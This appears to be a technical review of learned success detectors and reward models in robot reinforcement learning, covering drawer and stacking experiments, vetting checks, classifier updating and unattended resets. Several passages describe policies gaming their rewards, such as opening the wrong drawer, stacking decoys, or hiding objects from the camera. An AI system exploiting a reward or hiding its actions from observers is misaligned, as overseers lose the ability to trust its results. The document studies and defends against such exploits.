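|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
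| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 2.50. Wrong-drawer failures become more common despite scoring lower than successes, because both score well above the starting average of 0.38. If the policy changes only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts.

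Stronger optimisation makes small differences between the top scores matter more. With β = 0.02, wrong-drawer failures in this example would fall to about 6%. If those failures scored 0.85 instead of 0.75, they would rise to about 91%, and success would fall to 9%. *CriticHack* reports a similar collapse with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for generating its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

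The rule is better at predicting which outcomes will become more common than how large the increases will be. Applied to the first starting policy's attempts, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The average increases over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For another reward, the rule predicted a 27.7-point increase in success, but the measured increase was 15.5 points. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

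### Predictions made before training

The team tested the rule on a simulated stacking task and made its predictions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore of decoy stacks with target stacks, not with all attempts.

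When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. With the decoy in that favoured position, the rule predicted more decoy stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the team swapped the cubes, the rule predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule also predicted no increase when the decoy was in the favoured position but was sometimes blue, because Robometer was better at distinguishing the blue cube from the target, and decoy stacks again fell to zero.

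This suggests a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

The table shows the five cases in which the check predicted an increase.

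| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, attempts it would replace | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, developers' recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, other starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17%, 20% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20%, 69% |

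The check was right in all nine cases the team tried, including four in which it predicted no increase. The team made seven of the predictions before training. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a training run, so a person could label them from video.

However, the check can only assess failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has labeled separately. The engineer must also know which attempts a failure would replace. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would have been misleading, because most attempts stacked nothing and scored low. All nine cases come from one team and two tasks.

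### What happened on the physical robot

The team also tested some of the drawer policies on a Franka arm, with a physical cabinet built to match the simulated one. All the policies had trained only in simulation. The team tested three policies per reward for 40 trials each, and the starting policy for 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
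| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards' wrong-drawer rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the tendency toward wrong-drawer failures carried over from simulation to a physical arm. The trials do not show that a robot learning from real camera images would acquire this tendency, but Robometer's scores on videos of the starting policy's physical trials suggest that it could. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

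### Putting the other objects back

The team's fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, software restores the scene at each of the eight frames, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and renders the pictures again. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the arm pulled the upper drawer, the new pictures show the arm moving but the drawer staying still.

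On the drawer task, re-rendering with the objects moved back lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Policies trained with the re-rendered reward gained 14.1 points in success, about as much as with the true reward, with no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. On the Franka arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking task, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering without moving the objects back did not fix the problem.

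Simpler repairs failed. Training more gently only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. A rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm also cancelled it for 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because the arm usually nudged another drawer. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

Re-rendering requires the position of every object, so it does not work directly for a robot training on a physical table. In simulation, the same information is often enough to compute the true reward, which worked just as well on the drawer task. Re-rendering is therefore most useful for simulated tasks where success is hard to define in code but the irrelevant objects are easy to list. Even then, it could produce impossible images if the robot has to move one object to reach another.

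A small success classifier is easier to transfer to a physical robot. The team trained one for the drawer task on 384 simulated attempts labeled for success. Using it alone as the reward for the other starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not help further. On a physical robot, people would have to supply the labels.

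### A vetting procedure

An engineer can extend the *CriticHack* check to other kinds of failure. For peg insertion, she might proceed as follows:

1. **Record at least 100 attempts by the starting policy**, using the camera that will supply the reward.
2. **Label what happened in each attempt.** Useful categories might be a seated peg, a peg in the wrong hole, a peg on the rim, a dropped peg and an arm that never reached the board.
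3. **Stage the rare failures.** If only two attempts end in the wrong hole, steer the arm to produce 20 more. Keep these out of the overall average, because they don't reflect how often the policy fails this way.
4. **Score everything exactly as in training**, with the same instruction, prompt format, number of frames and stopping rule.
5. **Compare each failure type with the attempts it could replace**, and watch the highest-scoring failures. In the team's study of the other starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures.
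6. **Correct the reward and repeat the test on new recordings.**

Suppose 120 attempts include 20 seated pegs with an average score of 0.8, 15 pegs on the rim averaging 0.7, and 85 other failures averaging 0.1. Pegs on the rim score above the overall average of 0.29, so they should become more common during training even though they score below seated pegs. The engineer should reject this reward or add examples of pegs on the rim to the reward model's training data.

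If the reward is a yes or no, she should instead count how many failures of each type the detector accepts as successes. A detector that accepts none of 20 staged failures could still have a false positive rate of 14%, so she should stage more than 20 examples of any type the policy could easily repeat. She should also have someone watch a sample of attempts during training and count each type of failure, since the success rate alone would not have shown that the arm was opening the wrong drawer more often.

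## Whether a detector can stay fixed while the policy learns

Testing a detector on the starting policy's attempts covers only the failures that policy makes. After 300 attempts, the robot may bring the peg in at an angle that appears in none of the labelled pictures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of a method for training language models, describes the general problem that a reward model that predicts well on its training data may predict badly on the optimised policy's outputs.

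Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has to keep learning alongside the policy. They argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its labelled failures cover every state the robot could reach. *PAKT* instead freezes its classifier before training starts and relies on near misses recorded in advance to prevent false positives. Freezing also gives the learning algorithm a stable target. If the reward keeps changing, an action that was rewarded earlier may later go unrewarded, and the algorithm has to unlearn it.

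### Treating the policy's own states as failures

The best-known way to update a classifier during training is variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, tested in simulation. It works in rounds:

1. Before training, a person supplies examples of the finished task.
2. The robot runs its current policy and stores every state it visits.
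3. The classifier trains to separate the person's examples, labelled 1, from the visited states, labelled 0.
4. The policy trains on a reward computed from the classifier's output, and the next round begins at step 2.

If the detector gives a peg resting on the rim a score of 0.9, the policy will learn to rest more pegs there. Pictures of those pegs then enter the detector's training set as failures, and their score falls, so the exploit stops working without anyone having to notice it. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones.

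Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from random movements, and with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the distance from the goal at the end of an attempt, averaged over five training runs.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
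| Walking 3 m on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the walker barely left its starting point. VICE beat the true reward on two tasks, probably because its scores rise as the robot nears the goal. But the fixed classifier was trained on random movements, which rarely produce near misses, so it had few to learn from. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against a classifier trained on near misses, such as PAKT's, which learned from half-inserted memory modules.

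### What happens when the policy succeeds

VICE labels every visited state as a failure, including the ones where the robot has done the task. To see the effect, take one kind of picture, such as a seated peg. Let *g* be its share of the person's examples and *q* its share of the policy's pictures. If training draws equally from both groups, this kind of picture contributes the following to the classifier's loss when the classifier gives it a score of *D*:

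$$-g\log D - q\log(1-D)$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so −*g*/*D* + *q*/(1 − *D*) = 0, which gives

$$D = \frac{g}{g+q} = \frac{p(\text{goal})}{p(\text{goal}) + p(\text{policy})}$$

A peg on the rim appears in none of the person's examples, so its ideal score is 0 once the policy has visited it. If all the examples show seated pegs, *g* is 1, and the score of a seated peg depends on how often the policy succeeds:

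| Share of the policy's pictures showing a seated peg | Ideal score | Reward, log *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The seated peg still scores higher than the peg on the rim, so a reward based on log *D* continues to favour success. But a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.85 would start rejecting every seated peg once seated pegs made up more than about 18% of the policy's pictures. They may stay well below that share if each episode ends as soon as the peg is in, but if the classifier looks only at final pictures, they would reach it when the policy succeeded about 18% of the time.

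Fu and colleagues try to remove the policy's influence by building it into the formula. Their classifier has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. The software already knows this number, so the network learns only *p<sub>θ</sub>*, which should match the probability of success once training settles. Luo and colleagues describe a simpler version for SERL, which keeps the usual log-probability reward.

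A related method, *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had problems after the policy succeeded. It trained a model to estimate progress from expert videos and kept updating the model during practice. For the policy's own attempts, the training target was 0.9 times the model's current estimate, which the team calls push-back. Repeated updates push the scores of unfamiliar images towards zero, while continued training on the expert videos counteracts this for images that resemble them.

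Push-back helped considerably on the harder simulated tasks, such as opening a door and using a hammer. On a simple reaching task, the policy's success rate peaked after a tenth of the training steps, and then its return declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the updates kept penalising the policy after it had begun to behave like the expert.

### Asking a person about the highest scores

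Singh and colleagues combined VICE with their queries, in which a person periodically labels the highest-scoring recent state. If the person labels it a success, its picture is added to the success examples. A failure label changes nothing, because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure. They also adapted VICE to learn from stored attempts, which made it fast enough for a physical robot.

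They trained a Sawyer arm on three tasks, starting with 80 pictures of success for each. In a variant without VICE, the classifier's only new examples were the pictures the person labelled. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Queries | Training time | VICE with queries | Queries only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
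| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Only the combination of VICE and queries solved all three tasks. The queries probably help VICE by adding successes from the robot's own attempts, which offset the successes that VICE has mislabelled. They also give the classifier examples of kinds of success that were absent from the first 80 pictures.

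The fixed classifier scored zero three times, while HIL-SERL, whose classifiers also don't update by themselves, had perfect scores. The systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. HIL-SERL used demonstrations and human corrections to keep the robot near familiar states, and Singh and colleagues used neither. Singh and colleagues also say that how badly a policy exploits a fixed classifier depends strongly on which failures the classifier learned from.

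### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) proposed a correction that needs no further human labels. They treated the visited states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, where η is the share of successes.

Write ℓ<sub>U</sub> for the average loss on the unlabelled pictures when the software labels them all as failures. Let ℓ<sub>F</sub> be the same loss for true failures alone, and ℓ<sub>S</sub> for the success examples if they too carried the label "failure". Since the mixture contains both kinds,

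$$\ell_U = \eta\,\ell_S + (1-\eta)\,\ell_F$$

The classifier should learn from the last term, which is ℓ<sub>U</sub> − ηℓ<sub>S</sub>. Both of those losses can be computed without knowing which attempts failed. If ℓ<sub>S</sub><sup>+</sup> is the loss on the success examples with their correct label, the total to minimise is

$$L = \eta\,\ell_S^{+} + \max(0,\ \ell_U - \eta\,\ell_S)$$

The maximum stops a flexible network from driving the difference far below zero by memorising the examples. (Xu and Denil allow a small negative slack.)

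Suppose 30% of the policy's pictures show a seated peg, and the classifier correctly gives these a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The loss is 2.30 for a seated peg labelled as a failure and 0.105 for a real failure labelled as one. The average loss, ℓ<sub>U</sub>, is 0.76, and nine tenths of it comes from the seated pegs. Subtracting 0.3 × 2.30 leaves 0.07, so lowering the scores of seated pegs no longer reduces the loss.

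In a simulated lifting task, Xu and Denil followed both kinds of classifier through training. The ordinary classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on but rejected more and more of those held back from training. It had evidently memorised irrelevant details to tell the person's successes from the policy's. The corrected classifier accepted all the held-back demonstrations and almost none of the held-back failures, and its policy became nearly as good as the expert. On a harder stacking task, the corrected method beat the ordinary one by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible result.

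η is hard to choose. The classifier rejects everything if η is too low and accepts everything if it is too high. η should also rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and found that 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also set it to 0.5 throughout. On a physical robot, a person could estimate η by labelling a small random sample of recent pictures. The correction also assumes that the policy's successes look like the examples. If the person always seated the peg upright and the robot seats it after a quarter turn, the subtraction doesn't stop the classifier from learning to reject the robot's version.

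### Old rewards, forgotten failures and moving success rates

Most algorithms for physical robots save effort by learning repeatedly from stored attempts. If the software stores each reward with its attempt, a peg on the rim that earned 1 before an update to the detector still counts as a success afterwards. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning rewards from people's preferences between behaviours, therefore rescores all past experience after every update to the reward model. This stabilised learning and improved performance considerably. *PRIMT* (2025) does the same. Singh and colleagues avoid stale rewards by computing each reward when the algorithm retrieves the image from memory, rather than storing it.

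A small classifier that takes 6 milliseconds per picture can rescore 30,000 pictures in three minutes, while a large model that takes half a second per picture would need more than four hours. An algorithm that learns only from fresh attempts doesn't need rescoring, but it requires many more attempts.

Rescoring can't remove all the instability, because the value function has learned from the old rewards and takes time to adjust to the new ones. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measured how much the reward for the same stored step varied from one update to the next. In simulated walking tasks, a training method that made rewards steadier also produced better policies, mainly when human feedback was scarce. The steadier rewards explain only part of the improvement.

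If an updated classifier trains only on recent failures, its scores for earlier ones may also rise again, and the policy can return to an old exploit. The simplest protection is to keep the old images in the training set. Singh and colleagues also blend pairs of images and their labels, so that a mixture of 70% success and 30% failure has a label of 0.7. This keeps the score from jumping after a tiny change in the image.

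If a detector changes during training, the success rates measured with it are hard to compare over time. Suppose a policy truly succeeds half the time, and the detector accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. The reported success rate is 57.5%. If an update makes the detector accept only 2% of failures, the reported rate drops to 48.5%, although the policy hasn't changed. To draw a consistent curve, an engineer has to rescore the old attempts with the new detector or have people count successes throughout.

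### Several detectors instead of one

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same job from different random starting points. If the reward is the lowest of their scores, a policy can earn an undeserved high reward only when every network overrates it. In Xu and Denil's simulated walking task, this method worked better than a single reward model at first, but the policy then deteriorated because it had reached states where none of the networks was reliable. Networks trained on the same images tend to be unreliable in the same states.

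Disagreement within an ensemble can also show where more labels would help. PRIMT selects the pairs of clips on which its networks' predictions vary most. Selecting by disagreement can miss a mistake that all the networks make confidently. If five classifiers were never trained on a peg on the rim and all score it 0.9, this method would pass over it, but Singh and colleagues' rule of checking the highest scores would find it.

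Xu and Denil had more success with a separate network that learned to recognise states like those in the labelled data and cancelled the reward in all other states. With a single reward model, the simulated arm had learned to drop an object while its gripper was out of the camera's view, and to hide the cubes it was supposed to stack from the camera. The added network withheld the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, but it would also withhold the reward from a new way of doing the task.

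### What current systems do

Frozen detectors are common in recent work on physical robots. *HACTS* (2025), a system for correcting a robot as it learns, follows HIL-SERL in training the classifier first and then querying it at every step while the robot learns to close a bin. Ayalew and colleagues updated their progress model only in simulation and froze it for their physical tests, where the robot learned from fixed recordings.

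*VLAW* updates its detector once. A general vision-language model was not accurate enough, so *VLAW* trained it further on labelled attempts from the first round, then left it unchanged in later rounds while the policy and a learned simulator continued to change. People still labelled every physical attempt, so the model had to judge only the simulated ones. Success across five kinds of physical task rose by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of them from the simulated attempts. RECAP instead retrains its value function in every round, using new human labels.

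Other recent methods update automatically or add a check. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses push-back during practice to reduce false positives in states that look familiar but the robot has not explored. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns its reward from expert demonstrations and adds a verification step for unfamiliar images. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes Sirius-Fleet, which predicts when a robot is about to fail and calls a person. Its predictor adapts as the policy improves, and the calls become rarer. Fewer calls are the intended result, but they could also mean that the predictor has started to miss failures.

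A detector does not always need updating. In *CriticHack*, Robometer and RoboReward stayed fixed while the policy learned to open the wrong drawer more often. The starting policy already made that mistake in 14% of attempts, so a person could have found the reward error before training. A fixed reward without that error, such as the re-rendered one, did not cause the same increase. Updating matters most when the policy can reach failures that nobody saw at the start, as in long runs or runs that begin with random movements.

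### Scheduled audits

A person can check the detector at fixed intervals, whether or not it updates itself. For the peg task, a reasonable schedule would be to review 20 randomly chosen accepted attempts, 10 randomly chosen rejected ones, and the five with the highest scores after every 100 attempts. If 15% of accepted attempts were really failures, the chance that a sample of 20 would include none of them is only 4%. That chance rises to 36% if 5% were failures, so rare errors may take several audits to find.

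The audits should start early. In one set of CriticHack's runs, wrong-drawer failures had already risen by the first checkpoint tested. The labels should record more than success or failure, because some successful attempts also opened the other drawer.

The person should judge from video or the real scene rather than from the arm's own readings. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tried to pick out the false successes among simulated attempts that the robot had marked as successful. Joint readings helped only because of speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a physical robot's sensors would not detect.

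Some of the human-labelled data must never be used for training. A fixed test set shows whether an update has made the detector worse at cases it used to judge correctly, while recent attempts show whether the policy has found a new exploit. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) provides about 3,100 labelled attempts by seven policies on 12 physical tasks. An engineer can estimate the risk of new exploits in advance by training a detector on six of the policies and testing it on the failures of the seventh. However, camera faults affected all but one of the policies, so a detector might recognise that policy from the image instead of judging the attempt.

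### One retraining cycle for the peg

Suppose a frozen classifier with a threshold of 0.85 has supplied the reward for 300 attempts, and it accepted 70 of the last 100. The person doing the audit checks 20 of those 70 and finds six pegs leaning on the rim. That suggests 21 false successes, although with such a small sample the number could be anywhere from about 8 to 38. The engineer then does the following:

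1. **She stops the robot and measures the damage.** She saves the policy and the classifier, then looks at all 70 accepted attempts. There are 21 false successes, so the true success rate is near 49%. Going back through the first 200 attempts, she finds a few more, the earliest at attempt 160.
2. **She collects examples.** She puts 14 of the 21 attempts in the training set and keeps 7 for testing, without splitting any attempt between the two. She then steers the arm to lean the peg on the rim 20 more times and to seat it properly 20 times from the same angles. Without the seated pegs, the classifier might learn that the gripper's angle itself means failure.
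3. **She retrains the classifier** on the old and new pictures together, starting again from the original pretrained network.
4. **She tests it.** The old classifier accepted all 7 of the leaning pegs she held back, and the new one accepts none. On the fixed test set, it still rejects the old failures and accepts 94% of seated pegs, compared with 96% before. Since 7 examples are too few to rule out a sizeable error rate, she plans an early audit.
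5. **She rescores the stored attempts.** The 21 false successes in the last 100 attempts now earn 0, as do the earlier ones. The old classifier had ended those episodes when the peg touched the rim, so she marks them as interrupted. Otherwise the algorithm would learn that nothing can follow a leaning peg, although another push might have seated it. *Rollout then Recycle* contains a similar trap, because the end marker on a failed attempt records only when the operator stopped it.
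6. **She updates the policy before the robot moves.** The learning algorithm trains on the rescored attempts until the value of a leaning peg has fallen. She also redraws the success curve with the new classifier, which lowers the latest point from 70% to about 46%.
7. **She restarts the robot and audits again after 50 attempts.** She looks for leaning pegs and also checks the highest scores, in case the policy has started putting the peg in the neighbouring hole.

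## Whether a robot can judge its own resets and run unattended

A reliable success detector saves little labour if a person still has to put the objects back after every attempt, as people did in Robometer's runs. A robot that practises alone needs answers to three more questions:

- Is the scene back in a valid starting state?
- Is the robot or an object stuck, so that further attempts are pointless?
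- Has an object left the robot's reach?

A wrong answer about success affects one attempt. A wrong answer about the reset can affect every attempt that follows.

### One missed reset

Suppose one policy seats the peg in half its attempts, and a second policy resets the task by pulling the peg out. In the first 40 attempts, the robot succeeds 20 times. After the 40th, the peg jams in the hole and the gripper slips off it, but the reset detector reports a successful reset because the gripper hides the hole. Attempt 41 therefore starts with the peg already seated. The success classifier labels the first image a success, gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt after a tenth of a second. The next reset fails in the same way.

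After 60 more attempts, the log shows 80 successes in 100, with no failures from attempt 41 on, but the robot has not inserted a peg in any of those 60 attempts. The algorithm has also stored 60 rewarded steps that contain no information about how to insert one.

Ending each attempt at the first image classified as a success hides the fault, because the attempt stops before the arm has moved much. If attempts ran for the full ten seconds, a recording would show the robot pushing at a peg that was already in. Instead, the attempts get shorter, which looks like progress.

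A simple guard is to run the success detector before each attempt and not start the attempt if the detector already reports success. This check would not catch a peg that had rolled off the table. Every later attempt would then score 0, however well the robot moved, and the policy would lose the behavior it had learned.

Missed resets occur on physical robots. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tests robot policies with almost no supervision. They examined 50 attempts at putting a plastic eggplant in a sink and found three false successes, all linked to failed resets.

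### A second policy that undoes the task

The most direct way to automate resets is to train a second policy with its own reward. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained such a pair in simulation and also used the reset policy to predict trouble:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go after that action. If the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over early.
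3. Otherwise the forward policy continues until its time is up, and then the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the software asks for a manual reset.

The forward policy may take action *a* in state *s* only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, *Q*<sub>reset</sub> is the probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the software would block a push that left the peg so close to the table's edge that only 30% of resets would succeed.

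In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated pushing task, the method eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. For a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. The method used a group of 20 networks to estimate value. With only one, the pushing policy failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

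The method cannot detect a danger until the robot has encountered something similar. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Several failed resets in a row are only indirect evidence that a state is irreversible. If a reset normally works 80% of the time and failures are independent, three failures in a row will still happen by chance about once in 125 resets. Waiting for more failures reduces needless calls for help but wastes more time when the robot really is stuck.

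In these experiments, the simulator could measure how far the scene was from its starting state, so no person had to judge the resets. Eysenbach and colleagues name judging resets as the problem to solve on a physical robot, which would have to infer from noisy sensors whether the scene was back in its starting state.

Later work on physical robots reduced manual resets but did not eliminate them. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) alternated between a forward controller and a reset controller, each with its own reward. In one physical task, the controllers switched every 20 steps, and the robot received an outside reset every 400 steps. The robot needed a few such resets to get out of certain states.

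### Disturbing the scene instead of resetting it

Leaving out resets can produce a policy that looks good only during training. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hand to move an object to a target without resets. The object stayed close to the target during training, but the policy did badly when they tested it from other positions. Once the object had reached the target, the reward did little to encourage moving it away, so the hand rarely practised bringing it back. The reward was accurate throughout, so a better success detector would not have revealed the problem.

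The R3L system alternates between two policies. The first tries to do the task and gets its reward from VICE, which keeps retraining a classifier on the policy's own states. The second disturbs the scene and gets a higher reward for unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, one network learns to predict the output of another network that never changes. The prediction error is the reward, and it is larger for images unlike those the first network has trained on.

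Any state can serve as a starting state in this loop, so nothing has to check whether a state is valid. Varied starting states also help the first policy learn to succeed from many positions. In simulation, a policy that returned the object to chosen positions worked on the easier tasks, but on the hardest one its results depended heavily on which positions the team chose.

Zhu and colleagues then left a physical three-fingered hand to practise on its own. It learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target in 17 hours, and to slide beads along a rod to within 2 cm of a target in 5 hours. The final policies succeeded from nearly all the starting positions tested, while VICE without the disturbances failed from most of them. People supplied example pictures of success before training but made no judgements during it.

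These tasks suited unattended practice because neither a mounted valve nor beads on a rod can fall out of reach. The team tested a loose object only in simulation. On a larger table, a policy that seeks unfamiliar states may push objects where the robot cannot recover them.

### Returning to states that a demonstrator passed through

MEDAL++, which Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, introduced, draws the robot back towards familiar states instead. A person first records 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it. Two policies then take turns, each with its own classifier:

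- **The forward classifier** learns to distinguish the last few pictures of each forward demonstration from the forward policy's own pictures.
- **The backward classifier** does the same with the earlier pictures of the forward demonstrations. The team can also add the final pictures of the undoing demonstrations.

Each policy receives the reward

$$r = -\log(1 - C)$$

where *C* is the probability from its own classifier that the picture comes from a demonstration. A picture that scores 0.5 earns 0.69, and one that scores 0.9 earns 2.3. The backward policy does not have to restore one exact starting scene. For peg insertion, it can leave the peg anywhere along the demonstrated route, so the forward policy sometimes starts close to the hole and sometimes far from it.

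In MEDAL++, each policy runs for a fixed number of steps, so a false positive cannot end its run early. But MEDAL++ does not check whether a reset worked, so the forward policy starts on schedule even when the backward policy has failed.

The team trained a Franka arm for 10 to 30 hours per task. People reset the scene during the first half hour to give the robot varied data, then about once an hour on average, and sometimes left it alone for several hours. The table compares the best policy from MEDAL++ with the best policy that only imitated the forward demonstrations, over 50 trials each.

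| Task | Imitation | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, positions as in the demonstrations | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, other positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The largest gain was on cube positions that the demonstrations did not cover, as expected from practice with varied starting states. The robot also learned to try again after a missed grasp or a failed insertion.

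People chose when to intervene, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these resets can be important for learning. Poor exploration could leave the robot stuck in one state even when it was physically able to get out. A scene that stops changing also harms the forward classifier, because VICE would keep labelling an inserted peg as a failure while it stayed in the hole.

*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (2023) replaced the small classifier with a vision-language model fine-tuned to recognise success. Its system, RoboFuME, started from a policy trained on existing robot data, some of it from another institution. The policy improved on five physical tasks with as little as three hours of practice. People no longer had to judge each attempt, but they still had to demonstrate the target task.

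Two later studies suggest that RoboFuME was sensitive to its starting conditions. *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (2024) reran it and found that practice improved on the starting policies by 10–25%, but results were weaker with fewer demonstrations. One policy released a spatula from too high and kept moving to the right, so some of its successes may have been luck. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024), a version with a larger dataset and a different image network could not do the test task at all after initial training. The researchers suspected that its value function did not cope with the broader data.

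### Testing policies around the clock

AutoEval has an explicit check for failed resets. It does not train policies. Laboratories submit finished ones, and a WidowX arm tests them day and night on tasks such as opening a drawer, moving an eggplant and folding a cloth. Each test has five steps:

1. The policy runs for a fixed number of steps.
2. A success classifier judges the final picture.
3. A reset policy returns the scene to a starting state.
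4. A reset classifier checks the result, and the reset policy tries again if necessary.
5. After about three failures in a row, the software sends a message to a person on call.

The success classifier is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled images per scene. In some scenes it can also output "invalid", for example when an object is out of reach. Without that third label, it would have to classify the situation as a success or a failure, and the robot would carry on.

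To train the reset policy, a person records 50 to 100 demonstrations that start from the ends of both successful and failed attempts. A policy that had seen only successful endings might know how to take the eggplant out of the sink but not how to retrieve it from behind the tap. Zhou and colleagues deploy a reset policy only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time, and they require the same accuracy from the success classifier. For drawers, a fixed program is enough. (In ENPIRE, Xiao and colleagues had coding agents build the automatic reset as well as the success check, with some human feedback, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*.)

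To prevent problems, the team also taped the drawer and the cloth to the table, covered one sink with plastic wrap so that the gripper would not jam, and limited where the arm could go. Software restarts the motors after a collision and repeats the affected test. Preparing a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

In one 24-hour run, AutoEval completed about 850 attempts and needed a person to intervene three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the same tests would have taken a human evaluator about 16 hours. In a separate test that ran the same policy 450 times over about 11 hours, the measured success rate fell after roughly eight hours. The team attributes the fall to overheating motors, so the robot now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

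The AutoEval paper compared the system with human scoring by testing six policies on five tasks, with 50 attempts for each combination. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, and AutoEval rarely misranked policies unless their success rates were close.

The agreement is good enough for ranking policies, but human evaluators recorded no successes in 13 of the 30 combinations, and policies that always fail are easy to rank below the rest. Individual scores can be very inaccurate. For one policy, AutoEval counted 12 successful cloth folds and human evaluators counted 3. The two counts differed in 12 combinations, and AutoEval's was higher in 10 of them. This suggests a small bias towards false successes, which missed resets would help to explain.

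Such a bias does less harm here than in training, because a finished policy cannot learn to exploit it. People can also correct it by reviewing the recorded attempts to relabel mistakes and remove failed resets, which takes one or two minutes for 50 attempts. Apart from that optional review, people define success by labeling the pictures, and they restore the scene when the robot signals for help.

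### Choosing another task instead of resetting

When a robot practises several tasks, the end of one can be the start of another. Putting a cube in a bowl, for example, sets up the task of taking it out. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action* (2025), a two-armed robot inserted and unplugged a graphics card for an hour without a human reset, though this run demonstrated an already trained policy rather than training it.

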